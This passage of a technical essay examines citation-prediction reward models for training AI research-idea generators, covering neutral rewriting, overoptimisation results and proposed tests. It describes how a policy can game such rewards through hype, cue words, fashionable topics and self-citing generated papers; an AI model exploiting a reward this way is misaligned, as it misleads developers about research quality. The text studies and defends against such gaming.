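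The result for rewriting is compatible with no effect. If Terra had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 14% of the time. The policy's own instructions also asked for restrained language, which may have left the rewriter with little to remove. A more direct test would compare how much promotional language the two policies use, since the rewriting step is meant to prevent hype.

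An imperfect rewriter can also leave the effect of hype on training unchanged, even if it removes most of the hype. Suppose four ideas are equally good, hype adds 0.1 to the score of one, and rewriting removes 90% of that bonus. The hyped idea then leads by only 0.01, but it gets the same advantage in training as with the full 0.1, as in the earlier example of four ideas. Rewriting helps much more when the ideas differ in quality, because the remaining hype is then small compared with the real differences.

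For a citation reward, a developer should also rewrite the papers that the reward model learns from. Otherwise the model learns from ordinary abstracts and then has to score text in an unfamiliar style. As with hidden names, the labels would still reflect how readers responded to the original text, but much of the effect of its wording would become noise.

### What rewriting leaves in place

A rewriter that preserves content also preserves false content. It can turn "a revolutionary detector with an astonishing 99% accuracy" into "a detector with 99% accuracy", but it can't detect that the test data leaked. In the system of Gu and colleagues, the rewriter receives only the idea, so it can't check a claim to be "first" either. The quality judge is given a literature review and penalises unsupported claims, which may partly explain why removing it did so much damage.

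The difference between content and style isn't always clear. Gu and colleagues print two ideas for the same request, one from before training and one from after. Their rewritten versions scored 3.27 and 4.64. The later idea proposes a more specific experiment, which is a real improvement. It also names ten existing systems, benchmarks and methods, while the earlier one names none. These names could show a better grasp of the literature, or the policy could have learned that names raise the score, and a rewriter has to keep them in both cases.

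Framing is even harder to neutralise. An author could present the lie detector as a way to catch deceptive AI systems or as a classifier for true and false statements in one dataset. Even in plain words, the first description makes the work sound much more important. Removing that framing could also be wrong, because the main contribution is sometimes recognising that a narrow technique is relevant to a large problem.

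Rewriting can also damage an idea, for example by weakening a claim that the evidence supports or by dropping a necessary technical term. Feld and colleagues had the students check their edited papers for such changes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge they still need to test how well their rewriter preserves content. With 384 ideas in each training update, people could check only a sample.

A developer could reduce the influence of framing by having the rewriter produce several versions of each idea, some starting from the broad problem and some from the specific experiment, and averaging their scores. This multiplies the number of versions to score, and it works only if the rewriter can broaden or narrow the framing without adding claims.

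## Training a model to predict citations and using it as a reward

Neutral rewriting changes the text a reward model reads, but the model still has to predict how many citations the work would get. Several groups have trained models to do this, and two have used the predictions as a reward for proposing research ideas.

### Predicting citations from text

*ForeCite* (Hull and Bihlo, 2025) reports the most impressive figure. Hull and Bihlo added a layer to existing language models that outputs the logarithm of a paper's average monthly citations. They trained the models on up to 16% of a collection of more than 900,000 biomedical papers. On other papers from the collection, the largest model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual citation rates. By the earlier formula, this model would put roughly 81% of pairs in the right order.

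But these test papers were a random sample from the same years as the training papers. If a topic took off in 2020, the model could learn this from some of that year's papers and apply it to the others, which nobody judging a new idea can do. Hull and Bihlo also trained a much smaller model only on papers from before 2023 and tested it on later ones. The correlation was 0.713 for the first month and 0.511 for the whole period to April 2025. A correlation of 0.511 corresponds to ranking about 67% of pairs correctly. Some of the decline is probably because very recent papers have noisier labels.

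The model also took far more than an idea as input: it used the full text, with metadata such as the journal's name where available. Even so, its predictions responded most to words in the title and abstract. Phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the predictions, while "moreover" and "additionally" often raised them. A policy trained on this reward could therefore raise its score by adding such words without improving the research.

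*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) is closer to what is needed for a reward, because its model uses only the title, abstract and date. Li and Jacobson trained it on preprints with the citation counts available by early 2021, then predicted five-year citations for papers from the first months of that year, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The language model that converts the abstracts into numbers is newer than the test papers, so its training data may include information about which ones became famous. Li and Jacobson also chose not to correct for field, so some of the correlation comes from predicting that machine learning papers will have more citations than mathematics papers.

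Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Impact*, added authors, venues and references to the text. They trained on papers from 2005 to 2017 and tested on papers from 2018 to 2020. Predictions for the later papers were typically off by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 2.0 for unseen papers from the training years. They counted citations to each paper's references only up to the year the paper was published, which prevents one kind of leak. But the five-year citation counts for 2017 papers run to 2022, so the training labels still contain information about what became popular after the test papers appeared.

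Cao and colleagues also altered 20 computer science papers to test what drives the predictions. Among the metadata, changing the venue had the largest effect, and changing the authors had a much smaller one. In the text, cutting material or swapping the topic changed predictions substantially, while shuffling the sentences did little. They conclude that the language model uses the content. This seems right, but a topic is content too, and the small effect of shuffling suggests that the predictions may not depend on the argument. They didn't test the changes that matter most for a reward, such as adding hype to a sound paper or a fatal flaw to an exciting one.

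### Accurate predictions and quality

A more accurate citation predictor isn't necessarily a better reward. Let $a$ be the correlation between predictions and citations, and $b$ the correlation between citations and quality. The correlation between predictions and quality can then be anything in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = 0.62$ and $b = 0.5$, the range runs from −0.37 to 0.99. Two models that do equally well on a citation benchmark could therefore be at opposite ends of it. A model near the top predicts the part of citations that comes from quality and misses only the luck and fashion, while one near the bottom predicts the fashion and misses the quality.

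### A judge trained on pairs

Tong and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, starts with 720,341 pairs of preprints, each pair from the same subcategory and a similar date. The more cited paper in each pair leads by at least 8 citations, and that lead is at least 30% of its citation count. The feedback comes mostly from physicists, since 83% of the pairs are from physics and only 10% from computer science.

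The reward model, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes some reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If six are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If all eight give the same answer, the advantages are zero, so the judge learns only from pairs on which its attempts disagree. The reasoning itself isn't rewarded, so it may include a thoughtful argument about a paper's lasting value even when the choice was made on other grounds.

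These are the results for the most accurate judge, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same years as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric Attention Scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

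The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. One small model scored 5.3% before training, presumably because it kept choosing by position. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

But the pairs are easy to tell apart. In the main test, one paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The ICLR pairs come from the top and bottom tenths of each year's review scores, and the Altmetric pairs differ by at least 96 points. Ideas that a policy writes for the same prompt will usually be much more alike, so the judge will probably make more mistakes on them.

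GPT-5.4, a strong general model with no citation training, scored 81.6% on the main test. That is 1.1 points below the trained citation judge, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 87.5% against 83.5%. Its training data may have included information about some of these papers' later success, but a developer should still compare any trained citation judge with a current general model given the same question.

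Tong and colleagues tested the trained judge on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the base model's release, so memory can't explain the rise in accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. But they counted citations in July 2026, when these papers were less than eleven months old. In physics and computer science, one paper in each pair still had to lead by 32 citations. The test therefore favours papers that were heavily cited almost immediately, and topic and visibility probably matter most for those.

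Two further tests control for authors and topics. One has 541 pairs in which both papers have the same computer science faculty member as an author, are in the same subcategory and were published in the same quarter. The other has 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a text model. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so the judge has learned more than which authors and broad topics are popular. The controls are imperfect because two papers by the same professor can have very different co-authors, and two papers with similar abstracts can use methods that are not equally fashionable.

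### Shared quality or shared bias

The best evidence that the judge learned something general is that it also got better at predicting review scores and online attention. Tong and colleagues interpret what it learned as a transferable part of "scientific taste". We would expect the judge to improve on citations, review scores and online attention if it had learned to recognize quality, because each depends partly on quality, but also if it had learned which claims excite people.

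Suppose each signal combines quality, with weight $q$, and an unrelated appeal, with weight $b$, plus independent noise. If every variable has variance 1, the correlation between citations $C$ and review scores $S$ is

$$q_C\,q_S + b_C\,b_S.$$

The correlation between the two signals is 0.26 if both have weights of 0.5 on quality and 0.1 on appeal, or if both have those weights swapped. We therefore can't tell from successful transfer which case we are in.

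The judge has probably learned something about both soundness and popularity. ICLR reviewers don't see authors' names, which makes reputation a less likely explanation for the transfer to review scores. But Tong and colleagues didn't match the ICLR pairs by topic, and the judge predicted Altmetric scores, which measure attention, at least as well as it predicted citations. A more informative test would use pairs in which popularity and soundness conflict, such as a famous finding that failed to replicate and an obscure one that replicated.

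### Rewarding the best idea in a group

The policy, called Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight such ideas for each paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Tong and colleagues used a smaller judge for this, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy on the main test.

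With four ideas and a consistent judge, the rewards would be:

| Idea | Comparisons won | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| Third | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so the first idea's advantage is $0.5/0.373 \approx 1.34$.

These numbers don't depend on whether the ideas are any good. Suppose all four ideas are for a lie detector that would be tested on its own training data. The one with the best abstract still gets +1.34, as would the best of four brilliant ideas. The policy learns which bad idea to prefer, but not that it should have proposed something else.

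The average reward also can't show whether ideas are improving or deteriorating during training, because every comparison has one winner and so the average in each group is always 1/2. A developer needs a fixed standard as well. For example, they could enter an ordinary published idea in each group and give no reward to any idea that loses to it.

### What the trained policy achieved

Tong and colleagues compared the trained policy's ideas with those of the same model before training, using 200 papers as prompts. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on each pair. The trained policy's idea won 81.5% of the time for the 30-billion-parameter model, and 83.0% of the time when the prompts were papers published after those used in training.

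Much of this improvement didn't require citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained the same policy with a language model judge that had never been trained on citations, the policy still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original model, and 70.5% on the later papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 points, and 12.5 on the later papers.

The three voters are a weak check on this because they received the same instructions as the judge, which were to say which of two ideas would have the higher citation count. A policy that exploited a weakness common to language models would win their votes too. AI reviewers have also agreed with each other much more than with people. The voters' majority was right for 84.4% of real pairs in the main test, but those were finished papers that nobody had optimised to score well with a language model.

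The trained policy won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from the three models that served as voters, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. Each model voted on its own ideas in some of these comparisons, so the result could understate the policy's performance.

### When a citation predictor chooses the ideas

Li and Jacobson tested a citation-based score without training a policy on it. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to combine an influential older paper with a recent one, repeated this 32 times, and kept the idea with the highest predicted impact. In a second version, Haiku made the choices itself. A third version produced a single idea by combining the older paper with a random recent one. GPT-5.4 then compared the results in 300 trials.

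Ideas chosen by the predictor won 48% of comparisons with unselected ideas and lost 36%, with the rest tied. GPT-5.4 rated the chosen ideas 0.82 points higher for significance on a ten-point scale and 0.24 points higher for clarity, with no detectable difference in novelty or technical soundness. This fits the evidence from published papers, where citations seem to track importance better than soundness.

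Ideas chosen by Haiku did better still, beating the predictor's choices by 62% to 22%, with the largest gap in technical soundness. Li and Jacobson acknowledge that Haiku and GPT-5.4 may favor similar ideas, although they come from different companies. The predictor favored its own choices 96% of the time, but this only confirms that it selected ideas by its own criteria. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 candidates partly because a longer search could find ideas that exploit the predictor, and reinforcement learning searches much more extensively than this.

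### Keeping the research goal fixed

Tong and colleagues' instructions allow the policy to apply a paper's ideas to other fields or introduce entirely new problems, so it could drift towards whatever the judge rates as popular. Kale and colleagues limit this drift by giving the policy a research goal and asking only for a way to achieve it.

A language model split each of about 100,000 computer science papers into a goal of roughly 100 words and an idea of roughly 200. It was instructed to leave out results and claims of superiority, which removes one obvious surface cue. Half of the papers were used to train the reward model and the other half to train the policy, so that the policy couldn't benefit from the reward model having memorized particular papers.

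The reward model reads a goal and an idea and predicts one of five classes of citations per year, from "very low" to "very high". It picks the right class 48.0% of the time and is within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5, without training on this task, scored 27.7% and 75.3%. The reward model's rank correlation with the labels is 0.756, higher than MIRAI's 0.62, but the two figures aren't comparable because Kale and colleagues balanced the classes. Papers with at least 40 citations a year make up about a sixth of their data but are rare in reality, and extreme cases are easier to rank. The test papers also come from the same years as the training papers.

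The five classes become rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. If the policy writes four ideas and all fall in the "low" class, they get equal rewards and the policy isn't updated. A reward based on wins would still promote one of them. But if three ideas fall in "low" and one barely reaches "medium", the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, as in the earlier example of the catchier title.

### Do the labels favour busy subfields?

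Kale and colleagues use the same citation thresholds for all of computer science, so their labels almost certainly depend partly on a paper's subfield. Suppose the median paper gets 2 citations a year in one subfield and 8 in another, and log citations have a standard deviation of 1.1 in both. About 3% of papers in the first subfield would then pass the threshold of 15 for "high", compared with 28% in the second, even if their quality were the same.

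The reward model's task can be solved partly from the goal alone. Simple classifiers that count words predicted the right class 34.5% of the time from the goal, 35.6% from the idea and 36.2% from both, compared with about 20% for guessing. Adding the idea to the goal improved accuracy by less than two points. The full reward model is much more accurate than these classifiers and may use the idea more. Training the same model on goals alone would show how much the idea contributes to its accuracy.

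This bias affects the policy less than it seems to. We can write the predicted reward as $t(g) + s(g, d)$, where $t$ depends only on the goal $g$ and $s$ also depends on the idea $d$. The four ideas in a group share a goal, so the training procedure removes $t(g)$ when it subtracts the group's average, and no idea gains an advantage from having a busy goal.

The policy can still propose a fashionable idea for a given goal. If the goal is to detect crop disease from photographs, it can propose a large language model whether or not one would help. The reward model's training data do little to prevent it from rewarding this, because each paper supplies only one goal and one idea. The reward model never sees two ideas for the same goal with different citation counts, although it has to compare such ideas when it is used to train the policy. Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for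 comparing arbitrary papers, but their own labels have a similar limitation.

### How many of the ideas were impactful?

Kale and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate ideas from published papers, then trained it with the reward. For 7,472 goals, they asked three language models whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the idea in the original paper. The impact rate is the share of generated ideas that received a yes.

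| Evaluator | Base model | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the policy trained with the reward, so it clearly learned to write ideas that language models rate more highly. The main result of 51.66% doesn't mean that half of its ideas would have an impact, since the figure could be 20% or 82% depending on the evaluator. GPT-4o usually decides the majority vote because GPT-4.1 answers yes so often and GPT-5.1 so rarely, and the vote stays within about two points of GPT-4o's own yes rate. GPT-4o is the oldest of the three, and GPT-5.1, the newest, answered yes by far the least often.

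Kale and colleagues describe the later ideas as more concrete, with clearer components and steps. That could be a real improvement or just a style that evaluators reward. Finding out requires comparing the ideas with what happens in research.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

One way to do this is to give a model only the literature up to some date, ask it for ideas, and check them against papers published afterwards. Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) uses later papers in this way to score individual ideas by their future impact. The outcome depends on what researchers later publish, so a persuasive abstract can't change it. But this method can underrate a good idea that nobody happened to pursue and overrate a bad one that resembles a popular paper.

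In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to whole research communities. They gave six language models the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers from January to August 2026. For each paper and proposal, they extracted the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language model then decided which of these matched, and rarer matches counted for more. The comparison still relies on a model, but deciding whether two plans are alike is a much narrower task than predicting impact, and they checked the model's answers against human ones.

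The 2026 papers don't match each other very closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the match among them as the human level. The models reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for cited literature. In machine learning systems, for example, other human papers covered 13.6% of the weighted parts of a 2026 paper's idea, while proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5 with assigned topics covered 2.0%. The models' proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches and plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

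The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because researchers writing in 2026 could read each other's new work. Proposals that matched no human paper could also be good ideas that people missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a blinded expert review. AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of them were weaker ideas. A reward based only on an abstract may also overrate AI proposals, since presentation is what the models already do best.

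Running the policies of Tong and colleagues through this test before and after training would be useful. If predicted citations teach a policy what researchers find worth doing, the trained version should match more of the later papers. Matching shouldn't become the reward itself, though, because a policy that only proposes what people were about to do anyway adds little.

### Carrying the ideas out

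The most direct way to test a research idea is to carry it out. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto involving more than 100 researchers in language processing, found that evaluators rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, compared AI and human ideas after people had carried them out. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models' initial advantage narrowed. Both studies of citation rewards stop before the ideas are carried out, when the models' advantage was largest.

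Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues show that any generated idea earned a citation. Their policies produced descriptions of research, and the only evidence that these would lead to well-cited papers comes from language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally and suggest carrying out some of them.

A convincing trial would randomly assign researchers ideas from the policy before or after training, without telling them which, and follow the resulting papers. Its size depends on the effect. If log citations have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.1$ and training raises them by $\delta$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

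$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

papers in each group. That is about 40 per group if training doubles citations and about 280 if it raises them by 30%. The second trial would be very expensive with human researchers. AI systems that run their own experiments could make it affordable, but the citations would still take a year or more to arrive.

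## Testing a reception reward before and during training

Until someone carries out a policy's ideas, a developer has to judge a citation reward by other tests. The reward's accuracy on past papers is a poor guide, because a policy can change features that human authors mostly did not change.

### Why accuracy on past papers isn't enough

Suppose a paper's reward is $q + b$, where $q$ is substance and $b$ is presentation, and that producing them costs effort of

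$$\frac{cq^2 + db^2}{2}.$$

A policy that maximises reward minus effort adds substance $q$ until $1 - cq = 0$ and presentation $b$ until $1 - db = 0$, so it chooses $q = 1/c$ and $b = 1/d$. If presentation takes a tenth as much effort as substance ($d = c/10$), the policy adds ten times as much of it.

A test on past papers can miss this completely. Suppose human authors differ in $c$, because some are better researchers, but all have the same $d$. Then their papers all have the same $b$, and the reward ranks them perfectly by substance. The test result depends on what varied among human authors, which may differ from what the policy can easily change during training.

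The policy in this example still improves its substance. But if its total effort is fixed, which is closer to a training run with a set number of updates, 10/11 of the effort goes to presentation, and substance reaches only $\sqrt{1/11} \approx 30\%$ of the level it could have reached. With a reward of $q + wb$, presentation's share of the effort is $10w^2/(1+10w^2)$, so cutting $w$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers that share from 91% to 9%.

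This is one way Goodhart's law can hold. The law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the labels, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score was still rising.

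They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is 0 for the original policy and grows as the outputs become less like the original ones. If $d$ is its square root, the gain in the gold score followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{or} \quad d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and with a larger $\beta$ the gain starts to decline earlier. Under best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance.

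Random error in the proxy can't explain a decline. If the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. That share is the square of the correlation between the two, or a quarter when the correlation is 0.5, so more optimisation would never make the outputs worse. The proxies must therefore have had other errors, such as giving high scores to outputs unlike any they were trained on.

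Training the proxy on more data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the 720,341 pairs of Tong and colleagues would raise it by about 2.5%. The formula also implies that the developer should allow more optimisation only as the logarithm of the data grows.

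The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, about the error rate estimated earlier for citation labels in computer science. But their noise was random, while citation labels have shared biases that more data doesn't correct.

Both studies used a model as the gold standard, and neither involved research ideas. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. The general pattern probably holds for a citation reward too, but the point at which quality starts to fall will have to be measured for each system.

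### How researchers have responded to metrics

Researchers have for decades had reasons to try to raise their citation counts. In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) analysed more than 120 million papers for signs that they had done so.

| Average paper | Earlier | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | 8.7 (1900) | 11.8 |
| Authors, for papers with at least five references | 1.4 (1900) | 4.5 |
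| Words in the abstract | 116 (1970) | 180 |
| Pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 |

The share of papers that cite their own authors' earlier work rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014, and reference lists became longer. Several of the features that grew also correlate with citations. Among 3.29 million papers, citations after five years had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the number of references, 0.26 with abstract length and 0.22 with the number of authors.

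Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law applies to academic publishing. The trends fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they could also have other causes. A larger literature gives authors more to cite, harder problems require bigger teams, and people who write more papers have more of their own work to cite. Page counts fell even though longer papers had slightly more citations, so authors weren't simply copying whatever predicts citations. They may have been splitting their work to increase their number of publications, another common target.

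Earlier research that Fire and Guestrin review gives more direct evidence of gaming. Some authors have sliced one study into several papers, had false papers indexed, or merged papers on Google Scholar to improve their profiles. In a survey with over 12,000 responses, most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics, yet many felt pressure to do it. The survey went to more than 110,000 people, so the respondents may not be typical.

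Human authors limit their gaming of metrics partly because they disapprove of it and could lose their reputations. A policy has neither restraint unless the developer puts something equivalent into the reward. Citations have been harder to fake than GitHub stars, which people can buy, because someone has to write the citing papers, but language models make writing them much easier.

### Generated papers that cite and review one another

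If a policy writes ten preprints that all cite one another, each has nine citations before anyone else has read it. Tong and colleagues kept training pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight, so each preprint could be preferred over a paper with one citation or none. This can happen unintentionally, since a system that searches for related work will naturally find its own earlier papers.

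Parts of a feedback loop already exist, since language models now suggest references and write some conference reviews, with the biases described earlier. The complete loop is still a prediction. In it, generated papers would supply many of the citations and reviews that train the next reward model, which would then train the next policy. Let $b_t$ be the citation advantage that some surface cue has in the labels for the $t$-th reward model, and let $b_0$ be its advantage among human authors. If a share $s$ of citations comes from generated papers, and training multiplies the cue's effect by $k$, then

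$$b_{t+1} = (1-s)b_0 + skb_t.$$

When $sk < 1$, the advantage settles at $b_0(1-s)/(1-sk)$. With $k = 2$, it settles 13% above $b_0$ if a tenth of citations come from generated papers, and 75% above if three-tenths do. If half or more do, it grows without limit. The value of $k$ is only a guess, and the model leaves out people who notice the cue and start to discount it. Still, the model suggests that a loop could look harmless at first and then get much worse as the share of generated papers rises.

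A developer can weaken the loop by removing citations between papers from the same system and counting each research group only once. They should also keep a set of labels from human experts that no generated paper can influence. AI-text detectors can give a rough estimate of $s$.

### Six tests, in order

The first five tests come before training, so a developer can reject a bad reward cheaply. The sixth continues throughout training.

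| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Score papers whose replication outcome is known | Papers that replicated don't score higher than papers that failed |
| 2. Insert a fatal flaw and leave the style intact | The score falls no more than it does after a harmless edit |
| 3. Rewrite the text in neutral wording | The ranking of the papers changes substantially |
| 4. Swap in a fashionable topic | The score rises by more than experts think the change is worth |
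| 5. Test on papers from later years | Accuracy falls towards that of a model without citation training |
| 6. Collect blind expert ratings during training | The reward rises while the ratings stay level or fall |

Tong and colleagues ran the fifth test. They also compared papers on similar topics, which partly covers the fourth. Cao and colleagues swapped the topics of 20 papers and tested on later years. Gu and colleagues trained policies with and without neutral rewriting and had two PhD researchers judge the final ideas. None of the three groups reports the first two tests, which are the most relevant to soundness.

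**Known replication outcomes.** Other researchers have compared citation counts with replication results, but a reward model's predictions could match those results better or worse than the counts do. The 164 papers that SCORE tried to replicate are a good starting point for testing this, since about half of them replicated. If each group has 82 papers, and each pair contains one paper from each group, a score unrelated to replication would rank the replicated paper higher in 50% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A result of 55% could therefore be chance and wouldn't show that the reward detects soundness. The developer also needs replication results published after the model's training data ends, because the training data could otherwise include them.

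To test whether the reward penalises a fatal flaw, the developer could take the lie-detector paper and add that the test statements also appear in the training data. A control version would get a harmless sentence of the same length, such as one about where the statements came from. If the reward falls only when a paper admits the flaw, the policy can recover its score by deleting the admission, so the developer should also include a third version that has the flaw but doesn't mention it. A reward model that reads only the abstract can't penalise that version, so the developer needs a separate check of the code or data.

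The gap between an idea's score before and after rewriting it in neutral wording is worth recording throughout training, even if it isn't part of the reward. If the gap widens, the policy is probably learning to write more persuasively.

**A fashionable topic.** This test needs experts because a new topic can make the work more important. The topic swaps by Cao and colleagues can't show how much of the change in predictions was justified. Results from Tong and colleagues suggest that field-specific knowledge matters a great deal. Training their larger judge on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training it on all fields raised it to 81.2%. Part of the gap between the two results is due to the amount of data, since the computer science set has a tenth as many pairs. The rest could come from learning which topics are popular in physics or what physicists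 consider good work.

**Later years.** A citation reward can fail on papers from later years because of how it encodes dates. Cao and colleagues found that a standard encoding learns a separate set of numbers for each year, so training on earlier papers never adjusted the numbers for 2018 to 2020. They replaced it with a continuous function of time. Every citation reward has to deal with this problem, because a policy's ideas always come after the training papers. Tong and colleagues avoid it when comparing ideas by leaving out the dates and telling the judge to assume that both papers appear at the same time.

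### When to stop training

Language models can't replace the experts in the sixth test. Gu and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. This reward model agreed with another language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 91% of pairs of ideas, but with the two PhD researchers on only 54% and 46%. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings agreed with the other researcher on about 75%. Some of this gap may have come from differences in the information given to the raters and reward models. Even so, a developer who checked the reward only against language models could have concluded that it was excellent.

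A rise in the reward during training is just as unreliable a guide. The average score of the Haiku-trained policy rose by 1.13 points during training, the most of the three policies trained on language models' ratings. But Haiku chose that policy's ideas over GPT-4.1's only 57% of the time, the lowest rate of the three. The scores come from different reward models, so the score gains are only roughly comparable.

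Reliable expert ratings require more comparisons than the two researchers in Gu and colleagues' study made. They preferred the trained policies' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the preference rate from 60% to 50% between two stages of training, a developer needs about 380 comparisons at each stage.

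That is expensive, so developers might check at only a few stages. At each stage, experts could compare new ideas with ideas from before training, without knowing which are which. They should see neutrally worded versions, since good writing also raises experts' ratings. If the reward has risen but the experts' preference hasn't, the developer should stop and return to the last stage at which both were improving. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't replace these checks. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early and didn't produce a better gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

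Expert ratings can become a target too. Choosing the highest-rated of many training stages will favour one whose ratings were high by chance, so a second group of experts should judge the final policy.

### Safer ways to use the score

A reception score does less damage when the policy gains less by exploiting it. One option is to use the score to filter out the lowest-scoring ideas before experts read the rest. Keeping the better-scoring half of a policy's ideas moves its output by a KL divergence of only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Keeping the best of 32, as Li and Jacobson did, moves it by about 2.5, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. The main drawback of a filter is that it removes unusual ideas whose value nobody has recognised yet. Passing a random 5% of rejected ideas to the experts would limit this loss and show them what the filter misses.

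A filter may not improve the ideas much, though. In the study by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the trained policy's ideas to single ideas from the untrained model in 60 of 76 comparisons. The count was the same when the reward model had picked the best of eight ideas from the untrained model. This suggests selection added little, although it isn't a direct comparison of selected and unselected ideas.

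Using predicted citations as a tie-breaker is cautious when a person chooses between two finished proposals, but it can have a large effect in reinforcement learning. If four ideas get the same soundness score, the tie-breaker determines the whole update. Dividing the reward differences by their standard deviation can then make the update large even when the predicted citations barely differ. The developer can prevent this by dividing by a fixed number instead.

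A third option is to make reception one term in a sum, but a high score on one term can then make up for a low score on another. In the reward of Gu and colleagues, an idea loses at most 1 point for misrepresenting the literature. The Haiku-trained policy's average gain of 1.13 points in predicted taste would more than offset that penalty, though this doesn't show that the policy misrepresented the literature. Larger penalties would help, as would giving no credit for taste to ideas below a minimum level of faithfulness.

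For most purposes, the best option is probably to use predicted citations as a first estimate of importance and multiply that estimate by the probability that the work is sound. A paper that is almost certainly unsound then gets a low reward even if it is predicted to be highly cited. Suppose the lie-detector paper scores 10 for importance and the careful paper scores 3. If each has a 50% chance of being sound, their rewards are 5 and 1.5. If a check then finds the leaked data and lowers the first paper's chance to 2%, while the careful paper passes and rises to 90%, the rewards become 0.2 and 2.7.

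Expert ratings can revise the importance score in the same way. If predicted citations correlate at 0.5 with importance and the average of three experts' ratings correlates at 0.79, the expert average should get about five times as much weight, assuming the errors in the two measures are independent. Predicted citations then matter mainly for ideas that no expert has read.

A developer can't check the soundness of every output, but random checks may be enough. If an unsound claim gains 1 point of reward and a tenth of outputs get checked, the penalty for failing a check has to exceed 10 points for such claims to lose reward on average. If checks catch only half of the flaws, the penalty has to exceed 20 points. Rare, large penalties also make training noisier, so it is usually better to check more outputs than to raise the penalty.
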